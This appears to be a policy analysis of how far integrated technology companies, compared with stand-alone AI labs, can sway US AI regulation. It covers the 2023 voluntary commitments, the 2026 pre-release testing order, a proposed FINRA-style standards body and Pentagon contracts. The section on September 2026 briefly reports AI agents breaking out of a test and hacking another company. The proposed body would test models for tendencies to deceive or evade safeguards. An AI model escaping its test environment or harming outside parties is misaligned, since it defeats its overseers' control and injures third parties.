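# The bargaining power of integrated technology companies over AI regulators

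## Two opposite predictions about size and political leverage

Governments in the United States, Europe and China regulate artificial intelligence through AI laws, competition law, platform rules, export controls and purchasing contracts. Many of the companies they deal with do much more than build AI models. Alphabet, Google's parent, trains the Gemini models, designs chips to run them, rents computing power to other firms, operates a search engine and a video site, and sells to the American military. An integrated company is one that, like Alphabet, develops AI models and also owns several related businesses. A stand-alone lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has AI models as its main business and rents most of its computing power.

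It is unclear whether breadth helps a company get its way with the governments that regulate its AI. A government that relies on a company's cloud may hesitate to constrain its models, but it can also threaten the company's cloud business. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP. Both effects are plausible at this scale, because officials have reason to want the spending to continue and the companies have a great deal to lose.

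### Who owns what

The integracted companies differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the labs.

| Company | AI chips | Cloud | Models | Consumer platforms | Pentagon classified-network agreement, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Own designs | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, YouTube, Android | Yes |
| Amazon | Own designs | AWS | Nova | Online store, Alexa | Yes |
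| Microsoft | Own designs | Azure | MAI | Windows, Bing, LinkedIn | Yes |
| Meta | Own designs | Mainly for its own use | Llama | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | No |
| SpaceX (with xAI and X) | Terafab project | Sells spare capacity | Grok | X, Starlink | Yes |
| Alibaba | Own designs | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | Taobao, Tmall | No |
| *OpenAI* | Mostly other firms' | Rents | GPT | ChatGPT | Yes |
| *Anthropic* | Mostly other firms' | Rents | Claude | Claude app | No |

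Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips partly to hedge against the dominance of Nvidia, the main supplier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). SpaceX is the newest and oddest member of the group. It acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, a year after xAI acquired the social network X, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Manuel's *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the AI segment has about 550 million monthly users, about 117 million of whom use Grok's AI features. It also lists the Colossus data centers and Terafab, a chip manufacturing project with Tesla and Intel. SpaceX also builds Starshield, a satellite network for government customers whose uses include target tracking and early missile warning, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market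 ambitions* (2026). Musk controls the shareholder vote, so a threat to the satellite business puts pressure on the same person who makes decisions about Grok.

The last column of the table comes from a letter to the defense secretary by Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which names the eight firms that agreed in May to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI won a place without owning a cloud business, and so did Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model. Meta is absent despite its breadth, though that proves little unless Meta wanted to be there. Anthropic is also absent. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic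 later lost its position in a dispute over limits on military use.

Stand-alone AI labs also depend on other companies for computing. Park, writing for the trade outlet Forkast, lists AWS, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft among Anthropic's suppliers. Built In, another trade outlet, describes OpenAI's agreements with AWS, Oracle, Google, Microsoft and the specialist provider CoreWeave. Some of these suppliers compete with the labs. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's filing quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Bloomberg Government gives the total in its headline, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A government with little leverage over a lab's own business might still be able to put pressure on the lab through its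 computing suppliers.

### What a side has if talks fail

Bargaining power is the ability to move an outcome closer to what one wants than it would otherwise have been. This definition is hard to apply because nobody observes the outcome that would otherwise have occurred. Much of a side's bargaining power comes from its no-deal position, which is what it is left with if talks fail. A side with a better no-deal position can demand more.

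The Pentagon spent much of 2026 reducing its dependence on a single AI supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that, quite apart from the quarrel with Anthropic, it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model". He told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On the unclassified side, Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on the department's GenAI.mil portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Michael presented the change as insurance against any one model falling behind. Warren cites reports that officials also hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its conditions. The motive makes little difference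 to the bargaining, because a buyer with several suppliers can more easily let one leave.

### Influence with and without lobbying

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of business power. Instrumental power is influence through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations, hiring officials and lawsuits. Structural power comes from others depending on a firm's investment or services, and it works without lobbying. A minister who expects a tax to close a factory may drop the tax before the company contacts the government. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this a "punishing recoil mechanism". *Are We All Amazon Primed* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes how later scholars came to treat structural power as mutual dependence, which can favor either side.

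Culpepper and Reinke (2014) argue in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* that large American banks could not defy their regulators during the bank rescues of 2008, because their future income depended on the American market. Many people drew nearly the opposite conclusion, taking the American bailout as proof that big banks dominate the political system. In Britain, HSBC did block the government's preferred plan for recapitalizing the whole industry. It could refuse because Britain was a relatively small part of its business.

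Business outside the regulator's reach protected HSBC, but an integrated technology company's extra businesses often lie inside it. Google's cloud and search engine are both within Washington's reach, and both have customers in Europe that Google would not want to lose. The bank evidence supports the idea that breadth across countries makes a firm stronger, but it provides very little information about the effect of breadth across product lines in one country.

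Culpepper and Thelen add another source of influence, which they call platform power. When very large numbers of people get goods, services and information through a company, it can count on them as tacit allies. Politicians leave such a company alone more because they fear its users' anger than because of jobs and investment. In a 2018 survey they cite, 56 percent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even at some cost to freedom of information, while only 39 percent wanted the government to do it. Companies can also openly appeal to their users for support. An interview with Thelen, Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, opens with Google using its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news.

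The alliance between platforms and their users can break, as it did in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms. The news turned European users against the platforms, and the outcry helped strengthen the EU's data protection law. Culpepper and Thelen expect platforms to lose when an event sets them against their users, or makes people think as citizens first and consumers second. They also expect platform power to matter less in courts and independent agencies, which voters cannot easily punish. Their article develops the concept and illustrates it with cases, but they acknowledge that the phenomenon was too recent for a systematic test. The article also predates chatbots. An AI assistant inside WhatsApp or Google Search may share its host's protection, but ChatGPT has its own users, so platform power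 does not cleanly separate integrated companies from labs.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The older argument favors the government. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how the terms between a multinational company and a host country change over time. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before the company invests, it can choose among several countries, so the host has to attract it with concessions. Once the company has built a mine or a refinery, it cannot move it, and the sunk investment gives the government leverage. Meanwhile, local firms learn the trade, and the profits flowing abroad start to look excessive. The government then demands more, from higher taxes to outright expropriation. This is called the obsolescing bargain because the original terms become obsolete.

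Copper in Chile gave the theory some of its best evidence, but also suggested that a company's alliances affected the outcome. When Chile nationalized the holdings of two American companies, Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got none. The theory did worse outside natural resources. Eden and colleagues report that bargains in high-technology manufacturing mostly failed to obsolesce, because companies kept bringing new technology that the host could not copy. One study of foreign carmakers in Mexico found the reverse of Vernon's pattern. The government was strongest when the companies entered, and the companies gained power as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them.

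AI companies resemble both the mine and the car plant. A data center, like a smelter, is hard to move. But a company can withhold the next version of its models or serve it from another country, and a government that wants another data center has a reason to treat the company well after the first is built. Vernon was also writing about foreign companies and host governments. That describes Google's relationship with the EU, but the US government is Google's home government and has its own reasons to want the company to succeed.

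### A worked example

A small calculation with entirely invented numbers illustrates how dependence and exposure have opposite effects on a company's bargaining power. Exposure here means the businesses a government can hurt, through other laws or contracts, to win a concession on AI.

Suppose a deal between a firm and a government is worth 100 to the two of them together. Write *f* for what the firm has if talks fail and *g* for what the government has. The surplus is what they gain by agreeing, 100 − *f* − *g*. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, published in 1950, picks the firm's share *x* that makes the product of the two gains, (*x* − *f*)(100 − *x* − *g*), as large as possible. The two gains always add up to the surplus, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gets its no-deal value plus half the surplus, and the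 firm's share comes to

*x* = (100 + *f* − *g*) / 2.

| Situation | Firm's no-deal value | Government's no-deal value | Surplus | Firm gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone lab | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Integrated company; the government depends on its cloud | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| The government can also punish the company's other businesses | −30 | 10 | 120 | 30 | 70 |

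Dependence on the cloud lowers the government's no-deal value by 30 points, and the firm gains half of that, moving from 40 to 55. Exposure then lowers the firm's no-deal value by 50 points, and the firm loses half of that, ending at 30, below the lab that owns nothing else. If exposure were 30 points instead, the two effects would cancel. In this model, breadth helps the firm only when it adds more to the government's dependence than to the firm's vulnerability, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

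In the last row the government gets 70 and punishes nobody. The threat works by making the alternative worse, and an observer who looked only for fines and canceled contracts would miss it.

Real regulation is more complicated than dividing 100 points. A legislature writes rules for everyone at once, and courts and safety agencies are not supposed to trade their judgment for favors. The model also assumes that each side knows the other's no-deal value, which may not be true in a first confrontation.

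### When a threat is credible

The −30 in the table assumes that the firm fully believes the threat. If it puts the chance of punishment at 60 percent, the expected loss is 30 points instead of 50, its no-deal value is −10, and it gets 40, the same as the lab. If it thinks punishment is less likely than that, breadth is an advantage again.

To be believed, a threat of punishment first needs a legal basis. If a court is likely to strike the punishment down within weeks, the firm can wait. The government must also be able to withstand the harm to itself, and the business through which it can punish a firm may be the same one it depends on. A government that punished SpaceX through its satellite contracts would have to find another source of missile warning. If the punishment also takes 20 points from the government, its no-deal value falls from 10 to −10, and the firm is back at 40.

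Finally, issue linkage, which means tying a concession on one matter to a reward or threat on another, requires one authority that can both seek the concession and deliver the reward or threat. A president who wants a concession on AI may control a defense contract but not a judge hearing an antitrust case. The European Commission enforces competition law but does not run member states' armies. The more authorities share power over a company, the harder linkage is for any one official.

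Companies' threats have to pass the same tests. SpaceX's contract lets it cut off Anthropic's computing on 90 days' notice, so it has the legal basis and can decide alone, but doing so would cost it $1.25 billion a month. A threat to abandon a half-built data center is even weaker, because the company would lose its own investment.

### The two predictions, and what would tell them apart

The first prediction is that integrated companies get softer rules than a stand-alone lab would, because governments come to depend on them for computing, investment and military services, and users defend their platforms. Some of the literature leans this way. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, see a tendency toward concentration in the market for the most capable models, warn about vertical integration, and list growing regulatory capture, in which an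 industry comes to steer its own regulator, among the possible results. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because the gains from a favorable rule go to a few firms while the burden is spread over everybody else. This claim is part of Dickinson's broader argument against new technology laws. Both works are mainly about large incumbents, and neither tests whether owning a cloud or a social network gives a company more leverage than wealth alone. The statistical work on lobbying and mergers is only partly about AI.

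The second prediction is that breadth makes a company more vulnerable to government pressure. Each additional business is one more thing a government can investigate, tax, exclude from a contract or refuse to approve, so an integrated company should give way on AI to protect its other businesses. A lab with one product gives a government fewer ways to apply pressure, although it may also have less to fall back on if the government acts against that product.

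The best evidence would come from one government making the same demand of both kinds of company at about the same time. If the first prediction is right, the integrated company should concede less, and officials should retreat when reminded how much they depend on it. If the second is right, it should concede more or sooner, and a threat to another of its businesses should precede the concession. The timing of the demand also matters, because on Vernon's account a company should get better terms before it builds than after. Breadth may also have made no difference, if a court or an election would have settled the matter the same way for any company.

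An account of each dispute should therefore establish what each side wanted at the start, what each could credibly threaten, what happened, and whether a stand-alone lab in the same position would probably have fared differently. The last is always a judgment, because there are only a handful of these companies and they differ in more than breadth. Anthropic, for example, asked the Pentagon for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so any comparison with Google's outcome has to account for that request as well as the firms' sizes. The result of a single negotiation can also mislead. Eden and colleagues describe research on foreign firms in India that separates success in one negotiation from the trend over several, because different factors may drive the two.

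A company's policy win is weak evidence of its power, because the government may have wanted the same outcome. An administration that dislikes AI regulation will give Google a lighter rule whether or not Google owns a cloud business. Researchers have often credited business with structural power only after proof that it prevailed against substantial opposition. Culpepper and Thelen observe that platform firms mostly fail that test because the public tends to be on their side.

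Quiet concessions cause the opposite problem. Comparing bank rescues across countries, Woll (2016) finds that finance's structural power was greatest when the industry stayed collectively inactive and left governments to carry the burden. Counting meetings and donations would have revealed very little of that power. Companies also concede quietly, by dropping a product or softening a policy before any official asks. Disputes reach the newspapers mostly when one side has misjudged the other, so press coverage probably underrepresents easy victories for both companies and governments.

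## Voluntary safety commitments in the United States, 2023 to 2026

On July 21, 2023, seven AI companies announced at the White House that they had agreed to the same voluntary safety promises. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were integrated companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection were stand-alone labs. One government had asked both kinds of company for the same thing at the same time, which is close to the comparison needed to test the two predictions against each other. But the promises required very little of the companies, so none had much reason to use whatever leverage it had.

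### The promises of July 2023

The Biden administration began working toward voluntary commitments in the spring of 2023. On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (White House, 2023). She and President Biden warned them that the industry was responsible for the safety of its products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). By June, officials and companies were drafting the commitments together. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) attributes the voluntary approach partly to a fear that regulation would move too slowly. Bloomberg Government attributes the resulting commitments to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying", though it is unclear which company secured which wording.

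*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) contains eight commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), and to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to copy the model. They would encourage outsiders to report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do. The last two commitments, to research social risks and to develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, contained little that anyone could check.

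Promises about particular models applied only to future models more powerful than any on the market when the promises were announced. The promises would also lapse once regulations on the same subjects came into force. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. It also added a sentence to its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) recognizing that companies with different roles in AI have different responsibilities, but the list of duties stayed essentially the same for all of them.

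The commitments did not address some of the hardest questions. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, note that they gave no guidance on when a company should release a model's weights to the public, and did not explain how bad test results should affect a decision to launch. Meta was then giving away some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant, so a rule on releasing weights would probably have kept at least one company from signing. The labeling promise did not cover text. Companies had to report risks such as bias but did not have to eliminate them. A New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, describes the terms as largely the lowest common denominator and cites experts who thought the companies already followed these practices.

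The commitments also carried no penalty for breaking them. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, promised to use every lever the federal government had, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that there was no exact plan for holding companies to their commitments. The real threat was legislation, and Congress was far from agreeing on any. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further than the commitments and endorsed a licensing regime for the most powerful models. This suggests that the big companies did not simply resist regulation while the government pushed for it. Licensing might have suited Microsoft, which could handle the paperwork more easily than a small competitor could.

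All seven companies accepted the same commitments, so those with broader businesses did not get easier terms. The breadth of a company's business could still have affected how seriously it took the commitments afterwards.

### Who kept them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories. It accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently judged every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met just over half of the indicators. The original seven companies scored as follows.

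| Company | Type | Indicators met, of 30 | Score | Met without government sharing and full red-teaming, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lab | 25 | 83% | 23 |
| Anthropic | Lab | 24 | 80% | 22 |
| Google | Integrated | 23 | 77% | 23 |
| Microsoft | Integrated | 22 | 73% | 22 |
| Amazon | Integrated | 20 | 67% | 20 |
| Meta | Integrated | 20 | 67% | 20 |
| Inflection | Lab | 11 | 37% | 11 |

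OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than all four integrated companies, but two indicators account for most of the gap. Only these two labs could show that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. Without these two indicators, OpenAI ties with Google and Anthropic with Microsoft, as the last column of the table shows.

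Sharing with the government is the more informative of these about bargaining, because direct access gave officials something they could not get from a company's website. Google, Microsoft and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, made testing agreements with the government in May 2026, at least 16 months after the two labs. Perhaps the labs had more to gain from official approval than a company that already sold the government cloud services and software. But the scores are not proof that any company refused. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept its word in private and still scored zero.

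The ranking also depends on which labs are counted. Cohere and Stability AI, two smaller labs that signed in September 2023, met 13 and 11 indicators. When they are included, the five labs average 56 percent, compared with 71 percent for the four integrated companies. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, matches the ranking more closely than breadth of business does, since its six members took the six highest places. Those six were also the companies that were building the most powerful models and could pay for safety staff.

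The companies had some of their worst results on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, apparently because it scores Palantir at zero in the first and gives it full marks in the second. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Google and Amazon met one, and Meta met none. Meta gives its models away and so has less to guard, which may explain its score better than a lack of diligence does.

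The breadth of some companies' businesses also made scoring difficult. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of abuse material. Wang and colleagues observe that a very large company can improve in one part of its business and get worse in another. Promises written for AI models don't cover most of such a company's business. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had already described compliance as patchy after the first year.

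### The order of June 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of returning to office in January 2025, but he left the voluntary commitments in place. His administration spent the next year removing rules on AI. Its attitude shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model and warned that the model was very good at finding security holes in software.

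The White House then prepared an order on advance testing and invited AI executives to the signing. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump was due to sign on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Accounts differ on how much the order then changed. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version, and Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, mentions an earlier draft with a much longer review period. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the shelved draft as nearly identical to the final one. If BGR's account is right, the decisive objection came from Sacks, a venture capitalist who had influence with the president. None of the three sources credits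 an integrated company with stopping the draft.

Trump signed the order on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 60 days to set up a review process, which works in three steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
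2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. The government asked for something more specific than it had in 2023, early access to a model, but it also put in writing that it would not require this access.

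The government still used other powers to limit access to models before the end of the month. An export-control order led Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These interventions gave the labs a pressing reason to want fixed rules when companies and officials discussed standards in early July. Stan reports that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines, and who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad.

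### The August framework and the companies' demands

The administration finished the framework around its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Google is an integrated company and the other two are labs, but all three build the leading closed models, whose weights stay on computers the developer owns or rents.

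On August 4 representatives of more than ten companies, including those three along with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, met the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House. The fullest account is 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The companies wanted quite different things:

- OpenAI wanted a single national standard from Congress in place of differing state laws.
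- Anthropic wanted mandatory tests by independent evaluators and a government able to block a dangerous release.
- Google proposed an industry-supported body under federal oversight to verify voluntary safety audits, with updates to existing law for matters such as child safety and copyright.
- Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on models themselves, and on open-weight models in particular.

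The White House sought previews of up to 30 days but secured only a process for requesting them, and it did not share the details with anyone outside the meeting. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to ask what standards the government was applying, arguing that companies needed clear rules instead of shifting instructions. After the meeting, it was still unclear whether the text was final. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary shared the lead.

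Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement to Yicai as a soft compliance system. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The June cases support this view. An official can ask politely for early access because both sides know that the government can issue an export-control order if the company refuses. In the terms of the worked example, the threat lowers what the company has if talks fail. Because the threat applies to the model, it works even on a lab with no other business, and the government did not need to threaten any company's cloud or consumer business.

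### Why open-weight models escaped review

At the August meeting, Trump's advisers told companies that the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, two people who attended told reporters. On safety grounds alone, the exemption is odd, because testing before release matters more for open models. A developer can withdraw a closed model if testers find a problem after launch, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

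Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argued against restrictions through a coalition, saying that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defense, and that without them a few companies with closed models would dominate the market. Dozens of companies signed public statements urging the government not to impose restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg story. Microsoft and Nvidia have a commercial interest in open models, because customers can rent Microsoft's computers to run models that others give away, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them. These interests explain why the companies wanted the exemption, but they are weaker evidence about why the White House granted it.

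The administration might well have exempted open models without hearing from Microsoft, because it had its own reason to worry about Chinese competition. In July the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of several strong Chinese models that summer. It came near the best American models at a fraction of the price, and its release set off a fall in AI-related shares. Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly over government approval of models. A voluntary review of open models would have burdened American developers while Chinese ones ignored it.

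The integrated companies also disagreed with each other. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had just proposed a review that would cover both open and closed models, while Meta and Microsoft had the opposite priority. Any bargaining power that comes from breadth therefore cannot have won all three companies what they wanted. The exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, so a startup with one open model and no other business also gets it.

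### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, is the best chance in this episode to see an integrated company trying to set the government's agenda. It called for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that brokerage firms fund and that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

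The new body would set benchmarks, and any model that met them would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for cyber and biological capabilities and for any tendency to deceive or evade safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. Smaller developers with weaker models would be exempt.

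Three days later Bloomberg reported that the administration was already considering something similar. The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), cites unnamed sources who describe a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it.

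| | June order and August framework | Hassabis's proposal | Bessent's plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | NSA and other federal agencies | Standards body under federal oversight | Independent regulator reporting to the SEC |
| Obligation | Voluntary, with no licensing power | Voluntary at first, then a condition of US deployment | Unclear |
| Period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release | Unclear |
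| Funding | Public | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Open-weight models | Left out for now | Included if frontier-class | Unclear |

Nadella, Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree in public, all praised Hassabis's plan, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, other lab leaders and European officials, which partly explains the praise. Praising the plan also committed them to little. Nadella endorsed a plan that would test open models, and within weeks Microsoft was campaigning against restrictions on them.

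The heads of the three leading labs agreed on outside testing, but this obscured their disagreement about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans they had published within a five-week period. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and give those that complied access to frontier models. Hassabis's plan required the least from an administration that had publicly resisted "an FDA for AI".

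### Whether Google led or the two converged

Some evidence suggests that Google led. Hassabis had been talking to officials for months, said the response was very positive, and went to Washington the following week to lobby for the plan. Bessent's plan later turned out to be similar and included the same comparison with FINRA.

The dates suggest that Hassabis's essay did not prompt the order or the plan. Trump's order, which established a voluntary review of up to 30 days, came six weeks before the essay. Bessent's plan reached the chief of staff within three days of the essay's publication, too soon to have been a response to it. Treasury also had its own reasons to think of FINRA as a model. Bloomberg's sources said that the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled hacking and technology companies tired of improvised decisions, and people who work in finance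 already know FINRA as an industry-funded regulator under the SEC. Hassabis's private briefings may still have influenced both the order and the plan, but no public document settles whether they did.

Convergence seems the better reading. Hassabis went beyond existing policy in proposing that the tests become compulsory and cover open models, but the August framework contained neither change. The government had already accepted the parts of his proposal that matched its policy.

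His plan got a warmer hearing than Amodei's, but probably not because Google is an integrated company and Anthropic is not. Amodei asked for a regulator with immediate power to block releases, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. A stand-alone lab that asked for an industry-funded body with voluntary tests would probably have had as warm a hearing as Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic, after all, saw the draft framework when Google did.

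### The capture objection

In the July newsletter *A FINRA for AI?*, Fortune's AI editor Kahn (2026) noted growing support for a FINRA-style body for AI and asked whether it was a good idea. The main objection is regulatory capture, the risk that rules intended to make AI safer end up protecting the companies that helped write them. As Axios observes, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process requires, while most startups and open-source developers do not.

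In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare the plan with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA requires its public board members to outnumber the industry's, but the three also describe a worry that the public members' own interests shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

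Hassabis told Axios that a majority of the proposed body's board would be independent, with prominent computer scientists alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Startups and universities whose models fall below the frontier would be exempt from the process, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests without help from the labs. The exemption deals with the burden on small companies fairly well. The design does less to limit the labs' influence, because they would supply most of the money and advise on the first tests, when the standards take shape.

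Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a better design could fix this. They would use only neutral, non-industry money to fund the work of deciding what counts as safe, and let companies fund shared testing equipment. They would also separate both functions from the evaluations. Another problem is that independent testers can examine only what a lab agrees to hand over. Companies can currently decide what to share release by release, under a nondisclosure agreement.

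### September and after

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026. By September the public debate had moved to responsibility for disasters. Current and former employees of the labs had warned that AI might cause human extinction, and Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and on governments to make safety standards binding. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

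Bessent said on CNBC that the labs had described a chance of catastrophe and then asked the government to relieve them of liability. "We will not do that," he said. He held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He also said the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

Bessent refused to give the companies legal protection, though Hassabis's framework had not asked for any, and he did not withdraw the plan for a standards body. The two issues are connected, because a company whose model had passed an official test could cite the result in court as evidence that it had been careful. A treasury secretary who wants to hold the companies responsible therefore has a reason to be wary of certifying their products. Bessent would not grant immunity in return for cooperation on testing, and he drew no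 distinction between a lab and a company with a cloud business.

In late September, the August arrangement was in place. It was a voluntary preview for closed models under unpublished terms, with export controls in reserve. It is unclear whether the administration was still pursuing a standards body in early December 2026.

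## Pentagon contracts and the limits suppliers could set

The White House asked AI companies for early access to their models, while the Pentagon demanded that integrated companies and stand-alone labs alike give up any say in how the military used them. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 it became the first American company to receive a supply-chain risk designation, which bars a supplier from specified defense work on security grounds.

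### How much each side needs the other

The Pentagon buys commercial cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared since December 2022. The four compete for orders that can total up to $9 billion through mid-2028. The Pentagon had awarded an earlier contract, worth up to $10 billion, to Microsoft alone, but canceled it in 2021 while Amazon was challenging the award in court. With four suppliers, the military depends heavily on the group but less on any one company.

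The contract matters far less to the companies. Spread evenly over five and a half years, the $9 billion ceiling comes to about $1.6 billion a year. The table compares that with each company's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. The equal split is only for illustration, since the Pentagon doesn't divide orders evenly and may never reach the ceiling.

| Company | Revenue, fiscal 2025 | An equal quarter of the contract, as a share of revenue | The whole contract, as a share of revenue |
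|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $717 billion | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| Alphabet | about $403 billion | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Microsoft | about $282 billion | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| Oracle | about $57 billion | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The AI contracts are smaller still. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each won an award worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Anthropic's award ran for two years, so it could bring in at most $100 million a year. The same amount would be about 0.025% of Alphabet's annual revenue.

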